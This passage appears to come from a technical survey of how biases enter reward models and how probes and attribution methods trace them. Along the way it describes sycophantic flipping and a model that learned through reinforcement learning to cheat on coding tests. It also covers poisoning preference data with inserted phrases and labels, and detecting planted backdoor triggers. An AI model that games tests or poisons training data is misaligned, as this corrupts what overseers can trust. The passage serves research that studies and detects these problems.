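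Much of the remaining contrast comes from what the annotators judged. In hh-rlhf they weren't choosing the more verbose response, so 39.0% means only that the verbosity head usually scored the rejected response higher, which a perfect measure of verbosity could also do. The 42.9% for helpfulness looks more like a fault in the head, but the auditor took the first 800 pairs in the file, not a random sample. If many of them came from the harmlessness part, annotators will often have rejected the response that helped with a harmful request.

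The targeted pairs are the best evidence in the audit, and they strongly support the verbosity head. They aren't fully independent of that head's training, because it was trained on HelpSteer, an earlier dataset with ratings for the same five attributes. The result for complexity is based on only 35 pairs. For helpfulness, a head that the auditor calls "instruction following" agreed with the ratings more often (71.0%) than the helpfulness head did, though the gap of eight pairs out of 200 could be chance. The heads also overlap heavily. The helpfulness and correctness outputs had a rank correlation of 0.94 on hh-rlhf, so most data can't be used to tell which of the two names fits better.

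Some of the head names are doubtful. Wang, Xiong and colleagues list 19 objectives on ArmoRM's model page, and "engagement", "relevance", "depth" and "harmlessness" aren't among them. "Readability", the only head that passed on hh-rlhf, appears there only as the readability of code. The five heads in the table match listed objectives, but the audit's claims about the other heads need checking against the list.

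Even a correctly named head doesn't show how its attribute affects the final score. ArmoRM's developers found that most heads' scores rose with verbosity, so they subtract a multiple of the verbosity head's score from the others before combining them. In the worked example on their model page, about synonyms for "beautiful", the verbosity head ends up with a coefficient of −0.11, so a higher verbosity reading lowers the final score.

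### Choosing the best layer

Researchers who fit a probe at every layer usually report the best one, which makes the result look better than it is. Suppose none of a reward model's 32 layers encodes an attribute. With 200 held-out responses, half from each class, each layer's AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.041. If the layers' errors were independent, the highest of the 32 AUCs would average about 0.585, and at least one layer would pass a 5% significance test 81% of the time. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the effect is smaller in practice.

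Hai and Li measured a similar problem by running their tests on pure noise. In families of 24 tests, at least one came out positive 83% to 95% of the time. After they corrected for the number of tests and for the extra variation from cross-validation, the rate fell to 3% or less in the settings with the most repetitions.

Their own layer scan covers only GPT-2 Small and BERT-base, with four attributes each. When every sentence had a marker, the AUC was close to 1 at every layer. When 30% of sentences had markers, the last layer was never the best, and using the best layer instead raised the AUC by 0.009 to 0.060. They advise researchers never to use the last layer. But both models have 12 layers, and if all 12 were equally good, there would still be about a 50% chance that the last layer was never the best in the eight combinations of model and attribute. Taking the highest of 12 noisy values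 also inflates the apparent gain. Luck is a less likely explanation for the best layer being the first or second in five of the eight combinations, although the eight aren't independent.

Early layers had an advantage in this experiment because the attribute was a word and the probes used the average hidden state over all tokens, which keeps a trace of every word. A reward head uses the last token's hidden state, which in an early layer may not yet contain information from the rest of the response. The last layer is also the only one that feeds directly into the head, so an auditor who wants to know what affects the score has a reason to probe it even if another layer gives a higher AUC.

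To correct for the selection, the auditor can fit a probe at every layer on one set of prompts, choose the layer on a second set, and measure the chosen probe once on a third. In the noise example, the chosen layer's AUC on the third set would average 0.5. The second set is also for any other choice based on comparing results, such as the regularisation strength or the token position. If there are too few prompts for three sets, the auditor can rerun the scan many times on control labels and compare the best AUC on the real labels with the best AUC from each rerun. To claim that one layer encodes an attribute better than another, the auditor also needs to test both layers' probes on the same responses from the third set.

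## Through which parts of training can a bias enter a reward model?

A probe that passes all of these checks still doesn't show how an attribute got into the hidden state or why the head gives it weight. Suppose a reward model favours confident wording. The underlying language model may have acquired that bias from its pretraining text or from instruction tuning. In the preference data, the better responses may happen to sound more confident, or annotators may have chosen some responses because they sounded confident. Any of these sources could produce the same bias in the score. Researchers have tested some of them in reward models and others only in ordinary language models.

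### Pretraining

A reward model starts with everything its base language model has learned, and only its head is new. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian and colleagues tested how much this affects the score. They used the ten open reward models from their one-token experiment, some built on Llama and others on Gemma, to rank single-word answers to 54 questions. Half of the questions asked for something good, such as the greatest thing ever, and half asked for something bad.

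The analysis used 263 words that experts had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships. On the positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative questions, so the models weren't simply scoring certain words higher regardless of the question. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

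Whether a reward model prefers "love" or "freedom" depends on its base model, though neither preference is clearly a learned bias, because nobody can say which answer is better. The ten reward models also differ in their preference data, which could explain some of the contrast. But in the one-token experiment, the model that favoured "love" and the one that favoured "freedom" came from the same developer, who trained both on the same data.

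The same split exists before any reward training. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, gave to 82 of the words as answers. Llama leaned towards agency and Gemma towards communion in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, so instruction tuning can't be the only source of the split.

The researchers also expressed the difference between the two language models as a reward. Working backwards from the e^(βr) formula for the optimised model, one can treat any second model as the result of optimising a first one against the reward

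r = (1/β) · log(q/p) + constant,

where p and q are the probabilities that the first and second models give to a response. The trouble is that tokens which neither model would ever write can dominate this ratio. A rise from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹ gives a log ratio of 6.9, while a rise from 0.2 to 0.6 gives only 1.1. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of p and q, which shrinks the first value to almost nothing and leaves the second at 0.44.

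With Gemma as the first model and Llama as the second, "Freedom" ranked highest of about 85,500 tokens for the "greatest thing" question. "Love" ranked second from last, above only a pair of formatting asterisks. "Freedom" also ranked above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that the researchers trained themselves, using identical data and settings, from the instruction-tuned versions of the same small Gemma and Llama models. On about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 steps, and remained for the rest of training. Further runs used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, Unified Feedback. The source of the data made little difference,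 but the amount mattered, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to close most of the gap.

Even that may not be enough for other base models. A Qwen-based reward model still differed from both the Llama-based and the Gemma-based ones after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from another group, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method includes a term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and this term may also preserve the base model's values.

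These training runs have two limits. Christian and colleagues used low-rank adapters, which add a small number of trainable weights and leave the base model's weights fixed. Training all the weights might remove an inherited preference faster. The runs also started from instruction-tuned models, so they show that a reward model inherits values from its starting point, but not how much of that inheritance comes from pretraining.

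It is also unclear how a preference in next-word probabilities reaches the score, since developers discard the layer that produced those probabilities. It may do so through answers that the preference data never covers. Suppose training gives a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model the same head, w = (2, 0), because the first entry of h separates good answers from bad ones. Suppose also that neither "freedom" nor "love" appears as an answer in the data, so no training pair corrects their scores. If the Llama-based model has 0.9 in that entry for "freedom" and 0.6 for "love", and the Gemma-based model has the reverse, the Llama-based model scores "freedom" 0.6 points higher than "love" and the Gemma-based model scores it 0.6 points lower.

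### Instruction tuning

The evidence about instruction tuning comes from language models, and two 2026 papers that share several researchers support partly different conclusions. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (July 2026) compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of five language models in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a cue towards a wrong option. The cue might be a remark such as "I think the answer is C", a false earlier answer attributed to the model, or a worked example with the wrong label. They counted a flip when a model answered correctly without the cue but chose the cued option with it.

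| Language model | Flips, pretrained | Flips, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

In four of the five families, the pretrained model almost never flipped. Qwen is the exception, perhaps because its developers used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, though the comparison can't test that explanation.

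A pretrained model might encode a cue without acting on it, so the researchers also probed its hidden states. They gave it the prompts on which the instruction-tuned model had flipped or resisted, and tested whether a difference-of-means probe could tell the two groups apart. The questions on which the instruction-tuned model flipped may simply be harder, so they ran the same probe on the prompts without cues. In the four families other than Qwen, the cue raised the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.09. In the instruction-tuned models, the increase was 0.20 to 0.31, and the paper concludes that tuning amplifies the signal three- to fivefold.

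That comparison exaggerates the change, because the first figure is relative to the control without cues and the second is relative to random directions. When the cue is a suggested answer, the average AUC exceeds chance (0.5) by 0.20 in the pretrained models and by 0.33 in the instruction-tuned ones. For five other cues, it exceeds chance by 0.04 and 0.23. So the pretrained models already encoded much about the most sycophantic cue, but little about the others. The probe on the pretrained model also had a harder task, because it had to predict another model's mistakes.

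The researchers could test OLMo 2 between training stages using its published checkpoints. Among questions the model got right without a cue, the flip rate rose from 5.3% after pretraining to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The probes' average AUC was 0.755 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.759 at the end of training. In this one model, most of the change came before any training on preferences.

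*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, October 2026) gives a reason to doubt the contrast between pretrained and instruction-tuned models. The July experiment gave both versions the same prompts, in the chat format developers use for assistants. The October paper reports that four of six pretrained models barely answer questions correctly in that format. A model that gets few questions right without a cue has few correct answers for the cue to flip.

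The pretrained models flipped often in plain text, which both versions can read. On questions that both versions answered correctly, instruction tuning significantly lowered the flip rate in four of the six models. It raised OLMo 2's rate from 33% to 43%, but that increase was no longer significant when measured on written answers instead of answer probabilities. The pretrained OLMo 2 flipped on 5.3% of questions in the July paper's chat format, compared with 33% here, although the two papers used different sets of questions and cues.

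In three of five instruction-tuned models, Gupta and colleagues reversed 69% to 92% of flips by resetting eight attention heads to their outputs without the cue. Resetting random heads reversed at most 8%. Copying the pretrained model's query and output weights for such heads into the instruction-tuned model barely changed how often it flipped. Those weights therefore don't account for the difference in flips between the two versions, although instruction tuning may still have changed them.

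Very little tuning is enough to produce flips in chat format. After fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue, the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B flipped at least as often in chat format as a version trained on 939,000 examples. This fits the jump in OLMo 2 after supervised fine-tuning. Cue-following in chat can therefore be a side effect of learning the format, even if no training example rewards agreement.

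Later training stages can strengthen the effect. The developers of two model families, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, followed supervised fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They then used reinforcement learning, with rewards from a program that verifies the model's output. The cue's effect on the probability of the wrong answer grew from the DPO stage to the reinforcement learning stage in 12 of 13 comparisons. Since the rewards came from verification, a reward model's preference for agreement can't explain this increase.

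Neither paper tested a reward model. But most reward models start from an instruction-tuned language model, so they may have some sensitivity to a user's suggestion before preference training. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models for sycophancy, which would be the counterpart of this sensitivity, and all five sometimes switched to the user's wrong answer. The test doesn't show whether that behaviour came from the starting model or from the preference data.

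### Response texts

Preference data can introduce a bias even if every annotator judges only quality, because an irrelevant feature may be more common in better answers. For example, suppose stronger language models wrote most of the chosen responses, and those models often open with "Great question". The phrase then helps predict which response was chosen, and, as with length, a training step doesn't separate the phrase from the quality.

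The Bradley–Terry loss even determines how large the reward for the phrase should be. Suppose that, among pairs in which exactly one response has the phrase, it is the chosen response 70% of the time, and that nothing but the outcome influences where the phrase appears. The loss is then lowest if the reward model scores quality as before and adds

log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85

to any response with the phrase. At 50%, the bonus is zero, and at 30% it is −0.85. The share of all pairs that contain the phrase doesn't enter the formula, though a rarer phrase gives the model less practice in learning the bonus.

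In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) experimented on a scalar reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. They inserted "Yes, you are right." at the start of some responses in HelpSteer3, a preference dataset. They varied how much of the data they contaminated and how often they added the phrase to the chosen response. Because they inserted the phrase after the labelling, annotators could not have favoured it.

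They then measured accuracy on ordinary test pairs and on pairs in which they had added the phrase to the rejected response. These are the results for standard Bradley–Terry training:

| Training data contaminated | Inserted phrases that went to the chosen response | Accuracy, ordinary pairs | Accuracy, phrase added to rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 85.5% | 91.0% |
| 20% | 50% | 85.7% | 84.9% |
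| 20% | 70% | 85.2% | 83.1% |
| 40% | 30% | 86.0% | 88.9% |
| 40% | 50% | 87.0% | 84.8% |
| 40% | 70% | 84.4% | 82.6% |
| 80% | 30% | 82.3% | 90.7% |
| 80% | 50% | 86.3% | 85.3% |
| 80% | 70% | 86.4% | 79.7% |

The last column matches the formula's prediction. At every level of contamination, accuracy was highest when the phrase had mostly marked rejected responses in training, because the reward model had learned to penalise the phrase, and adding it to a rejected response made the comparison easier. Accuracy was lowest when the phrase had mostly marked chosen responses. When the phrase was split equally between chosen and rejected responses, accuracy stayed close to its ordinary level, even with 80% of the data contaminated. Exposure to the phrase therefore had little effect compared with its association with winning.

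The harm is modest in most rows. When 70% of the inserted phrases went to chosen responses, accuracy was 2.1 points below the ordinary level at 20% contamination, 1.8 points at 40% and 6.7 points at 80%. Only the last drop is clearly larger than the differences that appear when the phrase carries no information. The result is also weak evidence of sycophancy, because the phrase is the same whatever the user wrote. The reward model could learn to react to those four words without learning anything about agreement.

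A dataset's averages may not show which features a reward model will learn from it to favor. Li and colleagues trained another reward model on Skywork preference data in which the chosen responses were shorter on average, at 623 tokens including the prompt, compared with 707 for the rejected ones. Its scores still rose with length on RM-Bench, with a correlation of 0.53. They take this as a sign that the Bradley–Terry objective itself is prone to making models favor longer responses.

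Other explanations are at least as likely. A few very long rejected responses could raise the average length of rejected responses even if the chosen response is longer in most pairs, and the preference for length could have come from the starting model. There may also be no length bias. Four of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested gave higher scores to longer responses on RewardBench2 but penalised padding when correctness stayed the same.

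Response texts might also carry a preference that no reader could see. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a favourite animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and fine-tuned a second model on them, and it picked up the same preference. The effect was stronger when both models had the same architecture. A filter for mentions of owls or cats can't stop this, because the sequences don't contain any.

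The evidence for subliminal learning comes from language models trained to imitate text, whereas a reward model learns from differences between two texts. If the same language model wrote both responses in every pair, its hidden traits would appear in both and largely cancel in h_chosen − h_rejected. But if one language model wrote most of the chosen responses and another wrote most of the rejected ones, the reward model might learn to prefer the first model's traits. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' scores correlate weakly with how closely responses resemble those of particular language models, but they measured recognisable style rather than hidden signals.

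### Preference labels

Labels can introduce a bias directly, and a small number of them may be enough. Li and colleagues started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses, and added pairs of responses that differed only in formatting. In 0.7% of the training pairs, the label favoured a version in bold over the plain one, and in 1.4% it favoured a version formatted as a list. The resulting reward model preferred bold text in 89.0% of comparisons and lists in 92.5%. A model trained without the added pairs preferred bold text in 49.0%.

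Roughly 500 pairs created a strong preference for bold text, whereas the phrase in HelpSteer3 had a much weaker effect across thousands of pairs. Two differences probably explain this. The labels always favoured the formatted version, so the loss kept falling as the bonus for formatting grew, with no upper limit like the 0.85 above. The two texts were also otherwise the same, so only the formatting difference in h_chosen − h_rejected could account for the label. Biased annotators would rarely produce such clean pairs, so the result shows how sensitive a reward model can be rather than how ordinary data affects it.

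An AI judge might pass on a preference that has nothing to do with the responses it compares. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested this by changing one part of Cloud and colleagues' experiment. The model with the favourite animal now chose among the number sequences instead of writing them.

The student, a neutral copy of the language model Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote five continuations of each number sequence. The judge was a second copy. For each continuation, the researchers computed how much more probable it became when the judge's instructions told it to love cats:

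Δs = log P(continuation | loves cats) − log P(continuation | neutral)

The continuation with the highest Δs became the chosen response, and the one with the lowest became the rejected response. The researchers used DPO to train one copy of the student on up to 30,000 such pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped. As a control, they trained a third copy on pairs selected by a judge without a favourite animal.

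Finally, they asked each student to name its favourite animal from a list of five. The table gives the change in preference for the judge's favourite relative to the control. (The paper doesn't state the unit, which is presumably percentage points.)

| Judge's favourite | Original labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 |

Swapping the labels makes this experiment convincing. Both students were trained on the same number sequences, so the texts alone can't explain why one developed a stronger preference for cats than the control and the other a weaker one. For cats, the student with the original labels scored higher than the control on 80% of the evaluation questions, and the student with swapped labels did so on 2%.

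The effect isn't dependable, though. It almost vanished for pandas, where the student with the original labels beat the control on only 44% of questions. Fine-tuning on only the chosen sequences, without DPO, gave much smaller shifts, such as +0.90 for cats. When Magistrali and colleagues ran a second round, using the trained students to write new sequences, the gap between original and swapped labels grew with fine-tuning alone but shrank with DPO, falling from 13.34 to 8.24 for cats.

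The judge's choices also conveyed its preference unusually directly. Each choice could carry up to 4.3 bits, because the judge picked an ordered pair from five continuations and there are 20 such pairs. The researchers describe the labels as carrying one bit per comparison. The choices were also based on exact probabilities under two sets of instructions, which an ordinary judge doesn't report.

In a more realistic version, the judge received two continuations and had to choose the one that better matched its inner preferences. With the original judge, the student trained on its labels showed a stronger preference for the target animal than the swapped student did on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. Magistrali and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but the 0% for cats is a consistent difference in the wrong direction. Both cat students also showed a stronger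 preference for cats than the control did on most questions, so something other than the direction of the labels was raising the preference.

In all of these tests, the student was a language model rather than a scalar reward model. A similar effect in a reward model is conceivable because DPO uses the same Bradley–Terry loss, with the implicit reward in place of w·h + b. Researchers could test for it by training a reward model on the judge's number sequences and checking whether it scores "cat" above "lion" as an answer about favourite animals.

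### The state of the human rater

Human annotators have systematic preferences too. For example, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found in existing preference data that people were more likely to choose responses that matched the user's views. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that a rater's condition while working is another source of bias. They suggest raters under sustained strain, perhaps after hours of reading distressing material, may come to prefer responses that offer immediate sympathy and validation.

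Their argument is about what would happen to the score if this were true. Suppose raters who are not under strain would choose a sympathetic response over a more practical one half of the time. Suppose also that 20% of labels come from raters under strain, who choose the sympathetic response with a probability 0.15 higher. The overall preference probability is then

0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.53.

A reward model that fits the original probability exactly gives the two responses equal scores. To fit the new one, it needs a gap of

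log(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 0.12.

This shift is systematic, so collecting more labels doesn't remove it. With more labels, the reward model just learns the gap of 0.12 more precisely. The same change in probability has a larger effect when one response is already favoured. Moving from 0.90 to 0.93 widens the fitted gap by 0.39.

Optimisation can enlarge the effect of this gap, as it does for length. If the two responses are the only options and start out equally likely, the ideal optimised model gives the sympathetic response 65% of the time at β = 5 and 77% at β = 10.

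Raters who share an employer, a schedule and the same distressing material may also shift together. This would make the average shift harder to measure but wouldn't change it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgements of raters in the same group. These raters provide only about as much statistical information as 48 independent raters. High agreement within such a group wouldn't show that its labels are unbiased, since everyone in it might have shifted in the same direction.

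This effect comes from a model in which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the 20% and the 0.15 for illustration. They have no direct evidence that preference raters change in this way. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see more disturbing material. Even if raters did shift towards sympathetic responses, that might not be a bias, because a person in distress may be better served by sympathy than by advice. Testing the idea directly would require records of which rater made each comparison, when, and what that rater had read beforehand, which public preference datasets rarely include.

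## Can a probe result be traced to one part of training?

Pretraining, instruction tuning, the response texts and the preference labels could each produce the same direction in a reward model's final hidden state, so probing the finished model can't show which of them did. For example, Fein and colleagues took their probe directions from finished reward models. Their AUCs for padding show how easily a probe can detect padding from those models' hidden states, but not whether Llama 3.1 or Qwen3 encoded it just as clearly before preference training.

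### Two confounds

One confound is the starting model, which may already encode the attribute and can pass on value preferences to the reward model. Shapira and colleagues describe a systematic tilt in a learned reward as "a statistical footprint of the feedback distribution". This is true in their theory, which assumes that the preference probabilities are known and that the score can be any function, so the starting model has no effect. A real reward model learns from limited data, so its tilt may come partly from the starting model.

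The other confound is that biased texts and biased labels usually occur together. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that longer responses are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference datasets. Annotators may like length itself, or the longer responses may be better, and the dataset would look the same either way. They also cite an experiment in which balancing the data by length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. Balancing therefore removed something annotators wanted, but the experiment doesn't show whether that was the extra content or just the extra words.

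### A two-by-two design

An experimenter can separate texts from labels by varying them independently. In neutral texts, confident wording is equally common in better and worse responses, while in biased texts it is more common in the better ones. Neutral labels mark the better response whatever its tone, while biased labels sometimes mark the confident response although it is worse. The experimenter trains four reward models from the same language model with the same settings, then fits a probe to each and tests all four on the same held-out responses. Here are invented AUCs:

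| | Neutral labels | Biased labels |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral texts | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Biased texts | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Biasing the texts raises the AUC by 0.25 on average, and biasing the labels raises it by 0.05. An experimenter who trained only the fully neutral and fully biased models would see a rise of 0.30 but could not tell how much came from the texts and how much from the labels.

The two effects add up exactly in this example, but they may not in other cases, because AUC can't exceed 1 and effects tend to shrink near that limit. There is an interaction if the label effect differs between the two rows. If the last cell were 0.97, biased labels would add 0.12 with biased texts but only 0.05 with neutral ones, and the average label effect would not be accurate for either row.

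Even a finding of no interaction depends on the scale. If the probe's readings follow normal distributions with equal spread, the four AUCs correspond to gaps of 0.36, 0.54, 1.47 and 1.81 standard deviations between group averages. Biased labels widen the gap by 0.19 with neutral texts but by 0.35 with biased texts, so effects that add on the AUC scale interact when measured in standard deviations. The experimenter should choose the scale before seeing the results and report all four cells.

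Each cell also needs several training runs. If the AUC varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03, one run per cell gives each average effect a standard error of 0.03, and a label effect of 0.05 could easily be chance. Five runs per cell reduce the standard error to 0.013. The interaction, measured as the difference between the two label effects, has twice the standard error of an average effect.

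Across the same four models, the part of the data that most affects the score can differ from the part that most affects the probe result. Suppose that the average score difference between confident and hedged versions of the same answer is 0 in the fully neutral model, 0.4 with only the texts biased, 0.8 with only the labels biased and 1.2 with both. The labels would then account for most of the learned bias, although the texts account for most of the encoding. Someone who looked only at the probe results would wrongly attribute the bias mainly to the texts.

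The claim that the texts caused the bias means that annotators with the same standards would not have produced it from neutral texts. Biased texts affect the head's weights only because the labels follow quality, which happens to go with confident wording. If the labels were random, the same texts would teach the head no consistent preference.

### A keyword the judge disliked

The keyword experiment in *Alignment Tampering* comes close to the case of biased texts with neutral labels. The researchers fine-tuned a language model so that its better responses to certain prompts tended to contain the word "AI" and its worse ones didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41.2% of the resulting pairs, only the chosen response contained the word, and in 0.1% only the rejected one did. The imbalance was similar when human annotators ranked the responses, with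 36.1% of pairs containing the word only in the chosen response and 1.3% only in the rejected one.

Given two responses with similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. A reward model trained on its rankings nevertheless scored the version with "AI" higher in 76.9% of matched pairs. The reward model's preference therefore can't have come from GPT-4.1 favoring the word.

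In another control, the researchers made responses with and without the word about equally good. Best-of-N selection then stopped raising the word's frequency, though a slight difference in quality was enough to raise it from 11.0% to 33.2%. This is weaker evidence about the reward model, because best-of-N also raised the frequency under outside reward models that disfavour the word. In those cases it was selecting the better responses, which happened to contain the word.

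To test whether the bias depended on the starting model, the researchers trained new reward models on the same preference data, starting from versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B that no one had trained to associate the word with quality. Reinforcement learning against these reward models raised the word's frequency from 10.0% to 21.4% for Qwen and from 11.0% to 15.0% for Llama. So the preference data can introduce the bias without a specially prepared starting model.

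### Controls for the starting model

The simplest control is to repeat the probing procedure on the starting model, with the same responses, layer and token position. If the new probe does equally well, preference training didn't create the encoding. This comparison also affects how to read the two-by-two table, because its four cells would look the same whether the starting AUC was 0.58 or 0.90. If it was 0.58, neutral training would have left the encoding much as it was, but if it was 0.90, neutral training would have weakened an existing encoding that biased training preserved.

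The auditor should fit a new probe to the starting model. Reusing the finished model's probe direction is a different test, which can fail just because training moved the attribute to another direction. Neither test provides information about the score, because the starting model has no reward head.

If different starting checkpoints receive the same later training, any consistent difference between the results must come from the checkpoints. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tests two checkpoints of the language model OLMo 2 this way. It trains both by reinforcement learning on the same stored responses, with the same random rewards and initial adapter weights. Over 16 paired runs of 500 updates each, the two checkpoints had different outcomes. A matched test for reward models would train each checkpoint on the same preference pairs in the same order.

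*Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that reward models sharing a pretraining run agree with each other more than those from different pretraining runs. Repeating only the preference training with new seeds therefore understates how much the result could vary. A bias that appears with every fine-tuning seed may still be due to chance in the one pretraining run they share.

### Controls for the labels

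Retraining the reward model on shuffled preference labels tests whether exposure to the texts is enough to produce the encoding. If the probe's AUC rises as much after retraining on shuffled labels as after training on real ones, the encoding didn't depend on the information in the labels. This test differs from giving a probe control labels, which leaves the reward model unchanged.

Randomising all the training labels largely destroys what a reward model learns about quality. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 80.4% on RewardBench when a quarter of its training labels were random, 75.7% when half were, and 53.2% when all were. But in one of the benchmark's four categories, the model trained entirely on random labels still scored 66.8%.

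A reward model trained on noise can still have consistent preferences, because the weights in its head will favour one side of any attribute that shifts the hidden state consistently. In the earlier example, where confident wording shifts one entry of the hidden state by 6, a 60% preference for confident responses made that entry 1.2 higher on average for chosen responses than for rejected ones. With 1,000 coin-flip labels, this difference averages zero across shuffles, with a standard deviation of about 0.19. A single shuffled run could therefore show a small bias in either direction, so the control needs several shuffles.

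Swapping labels was informative in the number-sequence experiment by Magistrali and colleagues, but it works differently in a reward model. Swapping every label also reverses the preference for quality, and it may leave the probe's AUC unchanged. The useful measure is the score difference on counterfactual pairs. If this is +0.5 with the original labels and −0.3 with the swapped ones, half the gap between them, 0.4, is the part that changes sign with the labels. Their average, 0.1, is the part that stays the same, and it probably comes from the starting model. The 0.4 still can't be attributed to biased annotators, because the effect of a phrase that merely correlates with quality would also change sign.

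Having another judge relabel the same responses can change the labels without changing the texts. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B labelled 2,400 responses to legal questions, and three other language models then relabelled them. The researchers used the same procedure to build preference pairs from each judge's labels and found the pairs largely robust to the choice of judge.

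Agreement between judges should be compared with the agreement expected by chance. One label in this dataset records whether the legal sources support a response's claims, and 86% of responses were "fully supported". Two judges who assigned labels at random in these proportions would agree about three-quarters of the time. All four judges are language models, so they may share a bias toward confident or well-formatted text. To attribute a learned bias to one judge, a researcher would have to train a second reward model on another judge's labels and find that the bias shrank. If it didn't shrink, the cause could be the texts, the starting model or a bias that both judges share.

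### Tracing a bias to individual pairs

A small part of the data can matter a great deal. In *Alignment Tampering*, mixing 5% of keyword-biased pairs into ordinary data produced about as much amplification as the full biased dataset. Influence functions are a way to look for such pairs without retraining the model once for each of them. They estimate how a property f of the trained model would change if one training pair counted slightly more:

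influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on that pair, ∇f is the gradient of the property, and H contains the second derivatives of the total training loss.

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied this to reward models built on Llama 3 8B. They took 15,000 pairs from hh-rlhf and changed only the labels, reversing 6.56% to favour longer responses or 4.17% to favour more sycophantic ones. They set f to the loss on a separate set of pairs in which the chosen response was helpful and concise, or helpful and free of flattery. Training on a pair with high influence makes the reward model favour those chosen responses less.

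Influence estimates detected the reversed labels better than GPT-4o and several outlier detectors did. In the original data, human annotators judged 47 of 100 flagged pairs to be mislabelled.

One could also set f to the average score difference on counterfactual pairs to rank the training pairs by their contribution to one learned bias. But each pair consists of two texts and a label, and a high influence doesn't show which of them contributed to the bias. Retraining with the label reversed or replaced would show this. Because the method takes the starting model as given, it also can't estimate how much of the bias that model already had before preference training.

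### Matching a reference model

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare a suspect language model with a public reference model. They fine-tune the reference to reproduce the suspect's hidden states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then add up the remaining distances between the two models across layers on new prompts. If the suspect has a behaviour that only a rare trigger sets off, the reference doesn't learn it from the ordinary prompts, so the total distance should grow near the trigger.

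Haselhorst and colleagues trained one suspect model, a Qwen2.5-7B, to quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts. The cosine distance between the models was typically about 0.0017. For general prompts about Harry Potter, which didn't meet the trigger condition, it was 0.0040, six standard deviations higher. The trigger prompts stood out clearly in all eight models with planted triggers. The signal for political censorship in two Chinese models was weaker, at less than one standard deviation in DeepSeek's model.

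The method identifies inputs on which a model behaves unusually, but not the training stage responsible. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version can't distinguish a deliberately installed behaviour from other effects of that tuning. One suspect model had learned to cheat on coding tests through reinforcement learning that dealt almost entirely with grading. It differed most from its reference model on prompts about grading, which could reflect either a disposition to cheat or only training on that subject.

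To apply this to a reward model, a researcher would match hidden states at the last token of each response. Most of the remaining difference might lie in directions that the head ignores, so the quantity to report is

w · (h_suspect − h_reference),

the part that affects the score. If the question is about labels, the best reference would be a reward model trained from the same starting point on the same texts with neutral labels.

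Length and hedging pose a harder problem because they occur throughout ordinary text. During matching, the reference model would learn to treat them as the suspect model does, and the difference between the two would vanish. Removing hedged responses from the matching data might help, but the researcher would already have to suspect a hedging bias. The method is much better suited to biases that appear only under a narrow condition, such as a reward model's preferences reversing when the prompt contains "SUDO".

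### Recovering a planted direction

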